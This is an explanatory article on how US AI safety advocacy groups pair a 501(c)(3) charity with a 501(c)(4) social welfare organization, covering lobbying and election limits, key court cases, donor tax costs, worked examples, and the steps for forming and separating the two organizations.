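# Paired 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organizations in US AI safety advocacy

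## The two tax statuses and why groups pair them

Several US groups that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, run two legally separate nonprofits with the same mission. One is a charity that does research and public education, and section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code frees it from federal income tax. The other is a social welfare organization, exempt under section 501(c)(4), that lobbies. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are one such pair.

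Pairing is much older than AI safety advocacy. Thomas and Kindell's *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, a training article for Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff, described it as increasingly common in the years after the 1997 ethics investigation of House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Gingrich's lawyer had submitted an exhibit listing 26 families of organizations, including the Sierra Club's, with each family sharing an address.

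### What each status allows

A 501(c)(3) organization must operate for purposes such as charity, science or education, and donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. These organizations are either public charities, which get money from many sources, or private foundations, which get it from a few and face stricter rules (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service). The 501(c)(3) in a pair is normally a public charity.

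Congress attached two political restrictions to 501(c)(3) status. In 1934 it required that lobbying form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. In 1954 it barred charities from taking part in election campaigns at all, a rule that Senator Lyndon Johnson added from the Senate floor with almost no recorded debate. The ban covers both direct and indirect participation in support of or opposition to a candidate for public office, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. Endorsing a candidate or donating to a campaign plainly violates it. A charity would also violate it by rating Senate candidates on their AI policies and backing the best of them, even if its criteria had nothing to do with party. A charity can lose its exemption for any amount of such activity, Chung notes, though it may still hold even-handed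 candidate forums and voter registration drives.

A (c)(4) must promote social welfare, which the Treasury Department interprets as the common good of the community. Like a (c)(3), it generally pays no income tax, but its donors get no charitable deduction. A business can sometimes deduct a payment to a (c)(4) as an ordinary expense, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*, though separate rules deny that deduction for lobbying and political costs. A (c)(4) has far more political freedom than a (c)(3). The IRS allows lobbying to be its only activity if the legislation is relevant to its programs. It may also take part in campaigns, as long as promoting social welfare remains its primary activity.

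That last condition has become a little less settled. The statute requires a (c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which Treasury has long read as "primarily". In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held instead that a (c)(4) may have no substantial purpose outside social welfare. Chung suspects the two readings may differ little in practice. The dispute matters most to a (c)(4) that plans heavy election spending, since lobbying for its own cause counts as social welfare under either reading.

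The permitted purposes of the two forms overlap, so a group working on AI policy could often qualify for either. It would choose based on whether it needs tax-deductible gifts or political freedom more. However, a charity that loses its exemption through excessive lobbying may not then become a (c)(4).

### What counts as lobbying

Much of what people loosely call lobbying falls outside the tax definition. Treasury's most precise definition is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A hypothetical Senate bill would require developers of the largest AI models to give outside testers access before release.

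Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator or an employee of the legislature that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. An analyst who emails a senator's aide to ask for support for a bill has lobbied, and so has a charity that volunteers testimony against a bill to a committee. A charity that drafts its own model law on AI testing and asks a senator to introduce it has also lobbied, because a specific proposal that the charity supports counts as "specific legislation" even before it is introduced. "Legislation" also includes any treaty that needs the Senate's consent, from the time the President's representative begins to negotiate its position with the other parties. Advocates of an international agreement on AI could therefore be lobbying long before the Senate has a text.

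Grassroots lobbying is an attempt to influence legislation through the public. If the charity uses its newsletter to argue that the testing bill should pass and to ask readers to call their senators, that is grassroots lobbying, because the newsletter refers to the bill, expresses a view on it, and encourages readers to act. Printing a senator's phone number, supplying a petition, or naming a senator as undecided also counts as encouragement. Without any encouragement, the newsletter would not be grassroots lobbying, however strongly it praised the bill. Treasury made an exception for paid mass media advertisements in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill, which it presumes to be grassroots lobbying even if they don't encourage the audience to act.

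Most research is not lobbying. A technical paper on how AI models behave under testing, for example, does not discuss legislation. A briefing for congressional staff on the general dangers of AI is also not lobbying, even while Congress has bills on the subject before it, if the speaker does not discuss the merits of any particular proposal or urge the audience to advocate for one.

"Nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" can reach a conclusion about a pending bill without counting as lobbying, provided it gives the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to contact legislators. Treasury gives two examples involving pesticides. In the first, an organization publishes a report on the advantages and disadvantages of using them and concludes that prompt regulation is necessary. This is not lobbying. In the second, an organization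 hires a consultant to write a "fact sheet" on several pending bills and sends ten thousand copies to citizens' groups. The
 exception does not apply because the fact sheet omits experiments that contradict its conclusion. By the same reasoning, a study of AI testing could endorse the imaginary Senate bill if it dealt honestly with the burden on developers and the evidence that testing misses problems.

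Most comments to agencies also fall outside the definition of lobbying, because legislation means the acts, bills and resolutions of a legislative body, and agencies are not legislative bodies. In one of Treasury's examples, an organization is not lobbying when it sends a state agency detailed draft rules for licensing day care providers a week after the legislature passed the licensing law. Nor would a charity be lobbying if it sent the Commerce Department comments on a proposed AI reporting rule. The exemption depends on the subject of the letter, though. If a department's officials were helping to write the AI testing bill, and the charity wrote to them mainly to influence its text, that would be direct lobbying.

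AI researchers are also likely to encounter the exemption for technical advice, under which a charity's advice to a committee doesn't count as lobbying if the committee asked for it in writing. The exemption doesn't cover a letter answering one staff member's request for information. If that letter takes a position on a bill, it will usually be direct lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis.

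Treasury wrote these definitions for charities that have chosen to measure their lobbying by spending. Other charities work with looser definitions. Chung notes that courts have found lobbying in articles that urged the public to react to general policy positions, even when the articles mentioned no specific legislation.

That choice also determines how much a charity may lobby. By default, a charity is subject to the "substantial part" test, which has no fixed threshold. *Lobbying* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, calls the test vague. A charity may instead make the 501(h) election, which sets a spending limit on a sliding scale. The limit is at most $1,000,000 a year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, and a charity that exceeds it pays a 25 percent tax on the excess.

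### The subsidy argument

People who defend making a gift's tax status depend on whether the recipient lobbies usually argue that the deduction is public money. A donor in the 24 percent tax bracket who deducts a $10,000 gift saves about $2,400 in tax. The charity receives $10,000, but the gift costs the donor about $7,600, and the Treasury in effect supplies the rest. If the charity then spends the gift on lobbying for a bill, taxpayers who oppose the bill have helped pay for that lobbying.

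In *Lobbying Issues*, another IRS training text, Kindell and Reilly trace the idea to *Slee v. Commissioner*, a 1930 appeals court decision about gifts to the American Birth Control League. The League ran a free medical service for married women and also sought the repeal of laws against birth control. Judge Learned Hand refused the deduction, writing that political controversies "must be conducted without public subvention; the Treasury stands aside from them." He would have allowed lobbying that served a charitable end, such as a children's charity seeking a law against cruelty. When Congress legislated four years later, it dropped that distinction and considered only how much an organization lobbies. There is little record of its reasons. Senator David Reed, apparently the sponsor, wanted to stop deductions for "selfish" gifts that advanced the donor's own interests, and complained on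 the floor that the text went much further.

### *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*

The constitutional basis for pairing a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4) comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Before the case, Taxation With Representation lobbied on tax policy as a (c)(4), while a sister charity published a journal and brought lawsuits. Their organizers formed a single new corporation, Taxation With Representation of Washington (TWR), to take over the work of both, and applied for 501(c)(3) status. The IRS refused because lobbying would be a substantial part of TWR's work.

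TWR sued, arguing that the lobbying limit violated the First Amendment by penalizing speech. It also argued that the limit denied it equal protection, because veterans' organizations may lobby freely and still receive tax-deductible gifts. A federal appeals court accepted only the second argument, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both.

Justice William Rehnquist based his opinion on the view that tax exemptions and deductions both work much like cash grants. Congress exempts civic organizations generally, and also lets donors deduct gifts to charities that do not lobby substantially. TWR relied on an earlier case in which California had required a declaration of loyalty from anyone who claimed a certain property tax exemption. Rehnquist saw no such penalty here, because TWR could still raise deductible money for everything except lobbying, and Congress had "simply chosen not to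 pay for TWR's lobbying." He considered the veterans' privilege a reasonable reward for service, and found that Congress had not drawn the line to suppress particular ideas. He accepted that charities might well do more good if they could lobby without limit, but left it to Congress to decide whether that was worth the cost.

The argument depends on TWR having another way to lobby, and the Court said it did. TWR could return to its old "dual structure", with a charity for other work and a (c)(4) for lobbying, as long as the charity did not subsidize the (c)(4). Some groups that filed briefs feared that the IRS would make such affiliates impossible in practice. The Court answered in a footnote that the IRS "apparently requires only" that the two be separately incorporated and keep records adequate to show that deductible gifts do not pay for lobbying, which it thought "not unduly burdensome".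 The justices were describing the agency's practice as they understood it, and the IRS has since spelled out further tests of separateness, for instance on shared staff.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but relied much more on the availability of a (c)(4) affiliate. In a concurrence that Justices Brennan and Marshall joined, he argued that section 501(c)(3) would be unconstitutional on its own. An organization that lobbies substantially loses its exemption and its eligibility for deductible gifts for all its work, including work unrelated to legislation. Blackmun considered this a penalty for exercising a constitutional right, not just a refusal to subsidize lobbying. In his view, the law is constitutional only because a charity can lobby through a (c)(4) affiliate and keep its (c)(3) benefits for its other work.

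Blackmun wrote that if the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, the First Amendment problems would be "insurmountable", because a restriction on the charity's speech is not cured by letting someone outside its control speak for it. In his view, the IRS also could not forbid the (c)(4) to lobby openly on the charity's behalf.

The three justices' view was not a holding, but a majority of the Supreme Court took up its central point a year later in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California*. Congress had barred public broadcasters that received federal grants from airing editorials, and the government cited *Regan* to defend the ban as a mere refusal to subsidize. The Court struck down the ban. It reasoned that a charity can separate its lobbying from its subsidized work by setting up an affiliate, whereas a station that got only 1 percent of its income from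 the grants could not editorialize even with private money. The majority added that a law letting stations editorialize through affiliates, with nonfederal funds, would plainly be valid. Rehnquist dissented and would have let Congress attach the condition to its money even without that option. The majority's reading gives charities a good argument that the Constitution requires the affiliate option, and that it is not just a loophole the IRS tolerates. Thomas and Kindell accordingly told IRS staff that a charity may both establish a (c)(4) for lobbying and control it.

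A pair thus lets a group fund one mission with two kinds of money. In AI safety, deductible gifts can pay for the charity's research on how to test AI models, and non-deductible gifts can pay the (c)(4)'s lobbyist to seek votes for a testing bill. The charity can also do a limited amount of lobbying itself. But its deductible money must not subsidize the (c)(4)'s lobbying, which could happen if the charity transfers cash to the (c)(4) or doesn't bill it for a shared employee's time.

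## Choosing a charity, a (c)(4) or both

Running a pair of organizations is worthwhile only for a group that needs both kinds of money. Many groups do well with a single organization, and the choice depends on what the group plans to do and who will pay for it. The table compares the three arrangements. "Sponsoring" a bill is used here as it is in California, where the sponsor is the outside group that proposes a bill to a legislator and works to pass it.

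| Activity | Charity alone | (c)(4) alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually through the charity |
| Meeting legislators | Yes; it counts as lobbying only if the charity gives a view on specific legislation | Yes | Yes, through either |
| Sponsoring a bill | Within the lobbying limit | Without limit | Without limit through the (c)(4) |
| Running "call your senator" advertisements | Within a lower limit | Without limit | Without limit through the (c)(4) |
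| Endorsing candidates | Never | Yes, as a secondary activity | Only through the (c)(4), as a secondary activity |
| Giving to a political committee | Never | Yes, as a secondary activity, but not to a federal candidate's own committee | Only through the (c)(4), on the same terms |
| Taking foundation grants | Yes | With difficulty | Yes, through the charity |
| Offering deductions | Yes | No | Only for gifts to the charity |

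A charity can lobby more than people often assume. Under the 501(h) election, its yearly lobbying allowance is 20 percent of its first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to the $1,000,000 cap. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. No more than a quarter of the allowance, here $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying such as "call your senator" advertisements. A charity reaches the cap at a budget of $17 million, so one with a budget of $100 million can spend no more on lobbying than one with $17 million. The limits therefore constrain very large charities and groups that depend on advertising, but not most small research groups.

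### How much election work a (c)(4) may do

A (c)(4) must "primarily" promote social welfare, and Treasury's regulation excludes campaign intervention from that category. The organization therefore has to know which of its spending is campaign intervention and what share of the total is too much, but the IRS hasn't clearly answered either question.

In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this combination unconstitutionally vague in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The IRS had refused (c)(4) status to the plaintiff, a conservative advocacy group. Judge Jia Cobb found several rival readings of "primarily" and wrote that the IRS "cannot even agree with itself" on how much political intervention is too much. An IRS commissioner had said in 2015 that a (c)(4) was safe if it spent less than 49 percent of its money on politics, while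 the agency had used 40 percent as a cutoff for expedited review of applications. Dictionary definitions suggested a third test, whether the group spends more on politics than on any other activity. In court, the IRS's lawyers argued that anything more than an "insubstantial" amount was too much and that the limit was well below 49 percent, but they would not name a number.

The other half of the test is harder to apply. An advertisement that tells people to vote for someone plainly counts as campaign intervention. For anything less explicit, the IRS considers "all the facts and circumstances", guided by 11 listed factors. Suppose a (c)(4) runs an advertisement in October praising a senator's support for an AI testing bill. The senator is up for reelection, the advertisement runs only in her state, and her opponent has attacked the bill. These facts all point toward campaign intervention.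 But if the advertisement refers to a Senate vote on the bill due that week, the timing and the reference count against that conclusion. The IRS has never explained how to weigh the factors against each other.

Freedom Path's spending shows how much depends on the definition. In 2012 the group paid for advertisements and mailings about Senator Orrin Hatch's reelection race in Utah. By the broad count in Campaign Legal Center's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), which draws on the IRS's filings, about 84 percent of the group's direct spending that year went to supporting Hatch or opposing his challenger, far over a 49 percent limit. If the count includes only express appeals to vote, as Freedom Path argued it should, the figure was 39 percent, comfortably under that limit.

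The IRS cannot easily fix the test. Since fiscal year 2016, riders to congressional spending bills have barred the agency from issuing new general guidance on the question and required it to keep using the standards of January 2010. Cobb asked both sides to propose better rules instead of sending the application back to the IRS, which would have had to apply the rules she had just found unconstitutional.

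Their proposals, and those of outsiders, now range from no limit on political activity to a complete ban. Freedom Path mainly argues that speech about candidates is social welfare, so a (c)(4) could do only that. Its fallback is a 49 percent limit. The IRS still wants political activity to be "no substantial part" of what a (c)(4) does. Campaign Legal Center, which works for disclosure of election spending, argues that "exclusively" means "solely" and that the limit should be zero. At a hearing in May 2026, the government urged the court not to set any bright-line test, as Glover (2026) reported in *US Asks Court To Reject Bright-Line IRS Political Activity Test*.

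The Fifth Circuit's stricter 2024 reading of the law adds to the uncertainty, but perhaps not by much. It binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it came from a dispute over a health care network that involved no election spending. The judges said in a footnote that the older test would have produced the same result, according to Covington's *501(c)(4) Organizations Could Face Additional Scrutiny Following Court Decision* (2024). Still, lawyers have become more careful. The law firm Steptoe reports in *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* that some advisers put the safe level at 30 or 40 percent of total activities.

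An AI safety group that mostly lobbies can tolerate the uncertainty. If it spends 5 percent of its budget on endorsements, it would probably pass every test except a complete ban. A group that plans to spend 45 percent on election work is relying on a former commissioner's remark. It would do better to put that work into a political organization under section 527 of the tax code, which exists mainly to influence elections. Super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums for independent election spending, are one kind of 527. A 527 must disclose its donors but a (c)(4) generally need not, which is much of the reason groups use a (c)(4) for politics. Donor privacy is not a reason to prefer a (c)(4) to a public charity, because a public charity can also keep its donors' names from the public.

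### The tax on political spending

A (c)(4) may owe tax on its election work even when that work is small enough for it to stay tax-exempt. Section 527(f) applies the 21 percent corporate rate to the smaller of the organization's political spending for the year and its net investment income, so a (c)(4) with no investment income owes nothing under this rule. One that spends $300,000 supporting candidates and earns $40,000 in interest and dividends pays tax on the $40,000, which comes to about $8,400.

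The law firm Wagenmaker & Oberly warns that the liability can be significant. A large liability is most likely for a (c)(4) that has an endowment or receives shares. Investment income includes gains on the sale of assets, and an organization that sells donated shares generally calculates its gain from the price the donor originally paid. For example, an early employee of an AI company might give a (c)(4) shares that cost $50,000 and are now worth $1 million. If the (c)(4) sells them in the same year that it spends $300,000 on candidates, it pays tax on the full $300,000, or about $63,000. It could avoid most of this tax by selling the shares in a year without election spending.

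The Section 527 tax covers attempts to influence appointments to public office as well as campaign intervention, so a (c)(4) could owe tax on advertisements urging the Senate to confirm a nominee for an AI policy post. Gifts to a super PAC also count as political spending. Election law does not limit how much a (c)(4) can give to a super PAC, but the gifts count toward the primary-purpose test. Campaign Legal Center points out that the IRS can still revoke the exemption of a (c)(4) that engages in too much political activity, even if it has paid the tax in full.

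### What a gift costs the donor

Suppose a donor with an adjusted gross income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to an AI safety charity in 2026. Two limits that Congress enacted in 2025 reduce the tax benefit. Donors who itemize may deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, and those in the top tax bracket save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) confirms both limits.

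For this donor, the 0.5 percent floor is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 to deduct. At 35 percent, the deduction saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750.

Congress set the 35 percent cap indirectly. The top rate is still 37 percent, but high earners must first reduce their itemized deductions by 2/37, under the formula in *26 U.S.C. § 68* (Counsel Stack's online copy of the statute). That cuts $975,000 to about $922,300, and 37 percent of that is again $341,250. According to The Tax Adviser, the formula affects people whose taxable income, before itemized deductions, exceeds $640,600 if single or $768,700 for a married couple, so it applies here. Without the two new limits, the gift would have cost $630,000.

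After the deduction, a $1 million gift to a charity costs the donor the same as a $658,750 gift to a (c)(4), which is not deductible. The charity gets about 52 percent more, so a donor who cares only about results should choose the (c)(4) if each dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good there. Whether lobbying for AI legislation meets that threshold is a matter of judgment, and the tax advantage is not large enough to settle the question.

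Other donors get a much smaller advantage, or sometimes none. If the same person gave only $25,000 to charity in the year, none of it would be deductible, so a gift to the (c)(4) would cost no more. Only about 9 percent of filers itemized in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. From 2026, filers who don't itemize can deduct up to $1,000 of charitable gifts, or $2,000 for a couple. Companies also face a floor. A company with $100 million of taxable income cannot deduct its first $1 million of charitable gifts.

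A donor who gives a public charity shares held for more than a year can usually deduct their full market value, up to 30 percent of income, without paying tax on the gain. A donor who gives the shares to a (c)(4) also avoids tax on the gain but gets no deduction. State income taxes, which the example leaves out, can further reduce the after-tax cost of giving to the charity somewhat.

### Weighing the three arrangements

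The best argument for a (c)(4) alone is simplicity. It has one board, one set of accounts and one annual return. An employee can finish a paper on AI testing and ask a Senate aide to support a testing bill on the same day, without anyone having to work out which organization should pay for each hour. The group can also decide late in a campaign to buy advertisements or endorse the bill's author without first setting up another organization.

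The main drawback of a (c)(4) is reduced access to funding. Wealthy donors lose the tax deduction, and private foundations find it harder to make grants to a (c)(4). Kindell and Reilly explain that under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a (c)(4) that lobbies cannot receive federal grants or loans. This may not matter to a policy campaign, but a group that hopes for a National Science Foundation grant to study AI models would need to do that work outside a lobbying (c)(4).

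A group that forms only a charity can draw on all of these sources. Foundations supplied 19 percent of the $593 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2024, by the Congressional Research Service's estimate, and AI safety research relies on institutional funders. In return, the group must stay out of election campaigns entirely and track its lobbying. It should also check that it is a public charity, because the tax code presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it passes certain tests, mostly of how broad its support is. A young research group with a single rich backer could unexpectedly be treated as a private foundation. Private foundations have no lobbying allowance and owe tax on whatever they spend on lobbying.

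A pair has the advantages of both, but it needs two boards, two sets of books and two annual returns. Steptoe advises pairs to separate and document all political and lobbying work, and to keep their cost-sharing agreements up to date. Much of this expense is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small group's budget. If a second organization cost $60,000 a year in accounting, legal advice and staff time, it would take 12 percent of a $500,000 budget but 0.3 percent of a $20 million one.

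A group should therefore begin by forecasting how much lobbying it will do, as tax law defines lobbying. If the total fits within a charity's allowance and the group has no interest in elections, a second organization adds cost with little benefit. If the total doesn't fit, the group has a strong reason to form a pair only if it also needs deductible donations or institutional money. When the forecast is uncertain, it is usually safer to start with a charity and add a (c)(4) later than to let the charity exceed its limit and risk its exemption.

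### Three invented groups

The first group is a laboratory that spends $2 million a year testing AI models for dangerous behavior. Its director testifies before Congress twice a year. If the director volunteers to speak for a bill both times, the testimony counts as lobbying, but the two appearances might cost $10,000 in staff time and travel, well under the laboratory's $250,000 lobbying allowance. The laboratory should therefore be a charity without a paired (c)(4). Its funding is a greater risk. If one founder pays for nearly everything, the IRS may treat the laboratory as a private foundation, and its spending on the volunteered testimony would then be taxable.

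The second is a campaign to pass a state bill that would require AI developers to report serious incidents. It has $800,000 for the year and plans to spend $150,000 on a lobbyist and $500,000 on advertisements asking voters to call their legislators. As a charity it could spend only $145,000 on lobbying, including at most $36,250 on the advertisements, so it should be a (c)(4). Most of its supporters give small sums and would gain little from a deduction, and it can cite published university research instead of paying for its own. It can also close once the bill becomes law.

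This campaign needs to check state rules on foreign money, which have multiplied recently. In Arkansas, for example, a group that has received anything of value from certain Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean sources in the past five years must register before it tries to influence officials, according to Steptoe. If the campaign advertises in the autumn of an election year, it should tie each advertisement to an upcoming vote where it can, so that its main activity still looks like lobbying.

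The third group is a research institute with a $20 million budget, mostly from foundations, and a Washington office that costs $3 million. Whether it needs a paired (c)(4) depends on how much of the office's work is lobbying. If the staff mainly brief congressional aides on AI risks and comment on agency rules, the lobbying might come to $400,000, and the institute can remain a charity. If they instead spend $1.8 million a year promoting particular bills, the institute would exceed its $1 million cap by $800,000 and owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $200,000. If this continued for several years, the institute would lose its exemption because its lobbying would average more than 150 percent of the cap.

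That institute has good reason to form a pair. It could keep $500,000 of lobbying in the charity, well under the cap, and move the other $1.3 million to a (c)(4). But it cannot simply move its foundation grants along with the lobbying, so it has to raise new money for the (c)(4). Two donors like the one in the earlier example could cover the amount by giving $658,750 each. If they would otherwise have given to the charity, the institute's research budget would lose $2 million.

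## Founding the second organization and keeping it separate

The institute with $1.3 million of lobbying to move can create a (c)(4) fairly easily. *The ABCs of 501(c)(4)s* (Ellis and Kingsley, 2020), a law-firm guide, calls the steps "relatively quick and simple". Keeping the two organizations separate is harder, because the IRS looks at how they operate as well as their founding documents.

### The steps in order

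The institute's board can authorize people to set up the (c)(4), or a few of its staff or directors can do so on their own. They begin by filing articles of incorporation with a state, usually the one where the organization will do most of its work. A (c)(4) can also be a trust or an unincorporated association, but incorporation protects its directors and officers from personal liability. The IRS requires particular wording in a charity's articles but not in a (c)(4)'s.

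The founders then write bylaws, which cover matters such as how the board fills vacancies and how many votes it needs to act. *The Connection*, a guide from the advocacy group Alliance for Justice, suggests reusing the charity's bylaws where possible, so that people who serve both organizations need to learn only one set of procedures (Schadler and Ratliff, 2024).

The first board meeting should come early because the remaining steps need the board's authority. The directors adopt the bylaws and a conflict-of-interest policy, elect officers, and decide who may open bank accounts and sign contracts. An officer then applies online for an employer identification number (the organization's tax number) and uses it to open a bank account in the (c)(4)'s own name.

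The (c)(4) must notify the IRS on Form 8976 within 60 days of its formation. It has to provide little more than its name, address, tax number, date and place of formation, and purpose, according to the IRS's *Requirement for Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. The fee is $50, and a late filer owes $20 a day up to $5,000. Since March 9, 2026, the IRS (2026) has accepted the form only through Pay.gov, the government's payment website, so guides that describe a different filing system are out of date.

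The IRS acknowledges the notice without deciding whether the organization qualifies as a (c)(4). The notice is also not open to the public, according to Inside Political Law's *501c4 social welfare organizations must provide notice to the IRS* (2016). Outsiders may therefore find little about a new (c)(4) in federal tax records until it files its first Form 990.

A (c)(4) can also file Form 1024-A to ask the IRS to confirm its status, but this is optional and does not replace Form 8976. A favorable ruling can reassure donors and help with state tax exemptions. If the IRS later changes its mind, Ellis and Kingsley explain, it cannot revoke the exemption retroactively as long as the (c)(4) has operated as it described in the application. For the ruling to take effect from the date of incorporation, the (c)(4) must apply by the end of the 27th full month after that date. A group incorporated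 on January 15, 2027, would have until April 30, 2029. A group that mostly lobbies risks little by applying, but one that plans a lot of election work has more reason to hesitate, since Freedom Path's long dispute with the IRS concerned an application that the agency refused.

The (c)(4) must make some state filings before it begins the activity they cover. It may need to apply for a state tax exemption, register before it raises money, and register as a lobbying organization. State definitions of lobbying are often broader than the federal tax definition, so an appeal to the public that the IRS doesn't count as lobbying may still require state registration. The (c)(4)'s fundraising appeals must generally state that gifts are not deductible as charitable contributions.

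### Who may pay the start-up costs

A new (c)(4) needs money for fees, legal advice and perhaps a fundraiser before it has any supporters. The safest sources are the founders and donors who give directly to the (c)(4). Two donors might each give the institute's (c)(4) $658,750. Either gift could cover these costs many times over, so it would make sense to secure one before spending anything.

Using the charity's money is riskier. The charity may make grants for specific charitable projects, but Schadler and Ratliff advise against using them for the (c)(4)'s fundraising or general overhead, which make up most of a new organization's expenses. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Formation and Control of a 501(c)(3) Affiliate* gives the same advice, because general support could end up paying for election work. Nonprofit Issues, an advice publication, warns that if a charity paid for its affiliate's fundraiser,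 the IRS would examine the subsidy very closely and would probably treat at least some of the resulting lobbying as the charity's own.

The charity could in principle lend money to the (c)(4). They would need a written agreement with a fixed term, a market rate of interest and adequate collateral, and the (c)(4) could not use the money for election work. Schadler and Ratliff suggest a membership list as collateral, but a new (c)(4) usually has no such list and little else to pledge. If the (c)(4) defaulted, the IRS could take that as evidence that the loan was really an improper gift. A loan therefore suits an established (c)(4) that is temporarily short of cash better than a new one.

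### Why a charity cannot simply convert later

The institute should form its (c)(4) while its own exemption is secure. If it instead kept spending $1.8 million a year on lobbying until it lost its charitable status, section 504 of the Internal Revenue Code would permanently bar it from becoming a (c)(4). The same bar applies to a charity that loses its status for supporting or opposing a candidate. Congress enacted the bar for lobbying in 1976 and extended it to campaign activity in 1987. The bar does not apply to churches.

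Without section 504, a charity could save deductible gifts for years, exceed its lobbying limit, give up its status, and spend the remaining money on lobbying as a (c)(4). The only lasting consequence would be that future donors could not deduct their gifts. Past donors' deductions would in effect have helped subsidize the lobbying, and under *Regan*, Congress may refuse to provide that subsidy.

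The charity's leaders might try to get around the bar by moving its assets to a new (c)(4) that they also control. Under *Certain transfers made to avoid section 504(a)*, a Treasury rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the recipient can lose its own exemption unless the IRS commissioner determines that the transfer did not avoid section 504. Letting the recipient use the charity's property counts as a transfer, but a sale at full value does not. A (c)(4) that had been getting free office space from a charity under common control could therefore lose its exemption if the charity lost its status for lobbying.

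### Who controls the (c)(4)

A charity has the most control over a (c)(4) if the (c)(4)'s bylaws let the charity appoint and remove its directors. If the (c)(4) dropped AI testing for another cause, the charity could replace the board. The IRS accepts this arrangement for a (c)(4) that lobbies. The arrangement is much riskier if the (c)(4) works in elections, because a charity may not direct any campaign activity, and directors it can appoint and remove might appear to be following its instructions. The two organizations count as related on Form 990 if the charity can appoint a majority of the (c)(4)'s board.

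Overlapping boards connect the two organizations more loosely. The charity's directors bring its views to the (c)(4)'s meetings, but the charity has no right to remove them from the (c)(4)'s board. Schadler and Ratliff see little risk in identical boards if the (c)(4) only lobbies, and Ellis and Kingsley agree. If the (c)(4) also supports candidates, Schadler and Ratliff would prefer that most of the charity's directors stay off its board. Ellis and Kingsley consider it more cautious to keep the shared directors a minority on both boards. If the boards are identical, they suggest having different employees manage each organization.

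Courts have accepted substantial overlap between paired organizations. In *Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Schultz* (1973), which Thomas and Kindell discuss, a charity had a taxable sister organization that took part in proxy contests, or fights over shareholder votes. All four of the sister's directors also sat on the charity's 16-member board, and the two organizations shared an office and some staff. A federal court upheld the charity's exemption, noting that the two had separate bank accounts and presented themselves to the public as separate, and that the IRS had accepted identical directors and officers at the American Civil Liberties Union and its charitable affiliate. The decision is less reassuring for a (c)(4) that endorses candidates, because the sister's disputed work involved corporate votes rather than public elections.

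Fully independent boards best protect the charity from having the (c)(4)'s actions attributed to it, but they leave the charity with no control over the (c)(4). If the (c)(4) backed a bill that the charity's research had criticized, the charity could only object or, if it had licensed its name to the (c)(4), enforce the license. Two organizations with independent boards are not related for Form 990 purposes unless someone else controls both.

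### A five-member board

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) define control of a nonprofit in two main ways. A person or organization controls a nonprofit if it can appoint or remove a majority of the nonprofit's directors. An organization also controls a nonprofit if its own directors, officers, employees or agents make up a majority of the nonprofit's directors.

Suppose the charity has nine directors and the (c)(4) has five. If two people sit on both boards, they make up 40 percent of the (c)(4)'s board, and this overlap doesn't make the organizations related. If three do, they make up 60 percent, and the (c)(4) becomes the charity's subsidiary, even though the three are only a third of the charity's board. Each organization must then list the other on Schedule R, the part of Form 990 for related organizations.

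Even with only two shared directors, the organizations can be related for other reasons. If a third member of the (c)(4)'s board is a research engineer on the charity's payroll, three of its five directors are directors or employees of the charity, and the (c)(4) is again a subsidiary. The same is true if the charity has the right to fill three seats, even if it fills them with outsiders. Two funders could also make the organizations related by together appointing a majority of each board, even if the boards had no director in common. A relationship at any time in the tax year counts for the whole year, so a third shared director who served only from January to March would make the two related for that year.

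Related organizations face no penalty for being related, but each must identify the other and report certain transactions between them, such as grants. A pair that keeps good records therefore has little reason to limit itself to two shared directors just to avoid the form. Researchers who rely on these disclosures can miss a closely connected pair, because the definition lets two organizations share an office, a mission and two of five directors without either listing the other as related.

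### When the IRS respects the separation

The IRS's general approach comes from *Moline Properties v. Commissioner* (1943), in which the Supreme Court refused a taxpayer's request to disregard a corporation he owned. Under the resulting rule, a corporation counts as a separate taxpayer if its founders had a real business purpose or if it went on to do business. Thomas and Kindell apply this rule to nonprofits by treating the activities an organization's exemption permits as its "business". A (c)(4) that raises money and lobbies for an AI bill is therefore doing business, even if a charity controls it.

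There are two exceptions. One is a sham, an organization that exists solely to avoid tax and does no substantial business. A (c)(4) that never met, raised money or lobbied might be a sham. The other is an organization that acts merely as another's agent. In the later case *National Carbide Corp. v. Commissioner* (1949), the Supreme Court asked whether a corporation operated in another's name, made commitments that bound the other, and passed on the money it received. If the (c)(4) hired a lobbying firm under a contract that bound the institute, and sent its donations straight to the institute's account, it would look much more like an agent.

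For a charity with a (c)(4) subsidiary, Thomas and Kindell reduce this to four conditions:

- The (c)(4) is separately organized.
- It keeps its own records and bank accounts.
- The two organizations divide the time of any paid officers, directors and employees they share according to the work done for each.
- They divide the cost of other shared goods, services and facilities reasonably.

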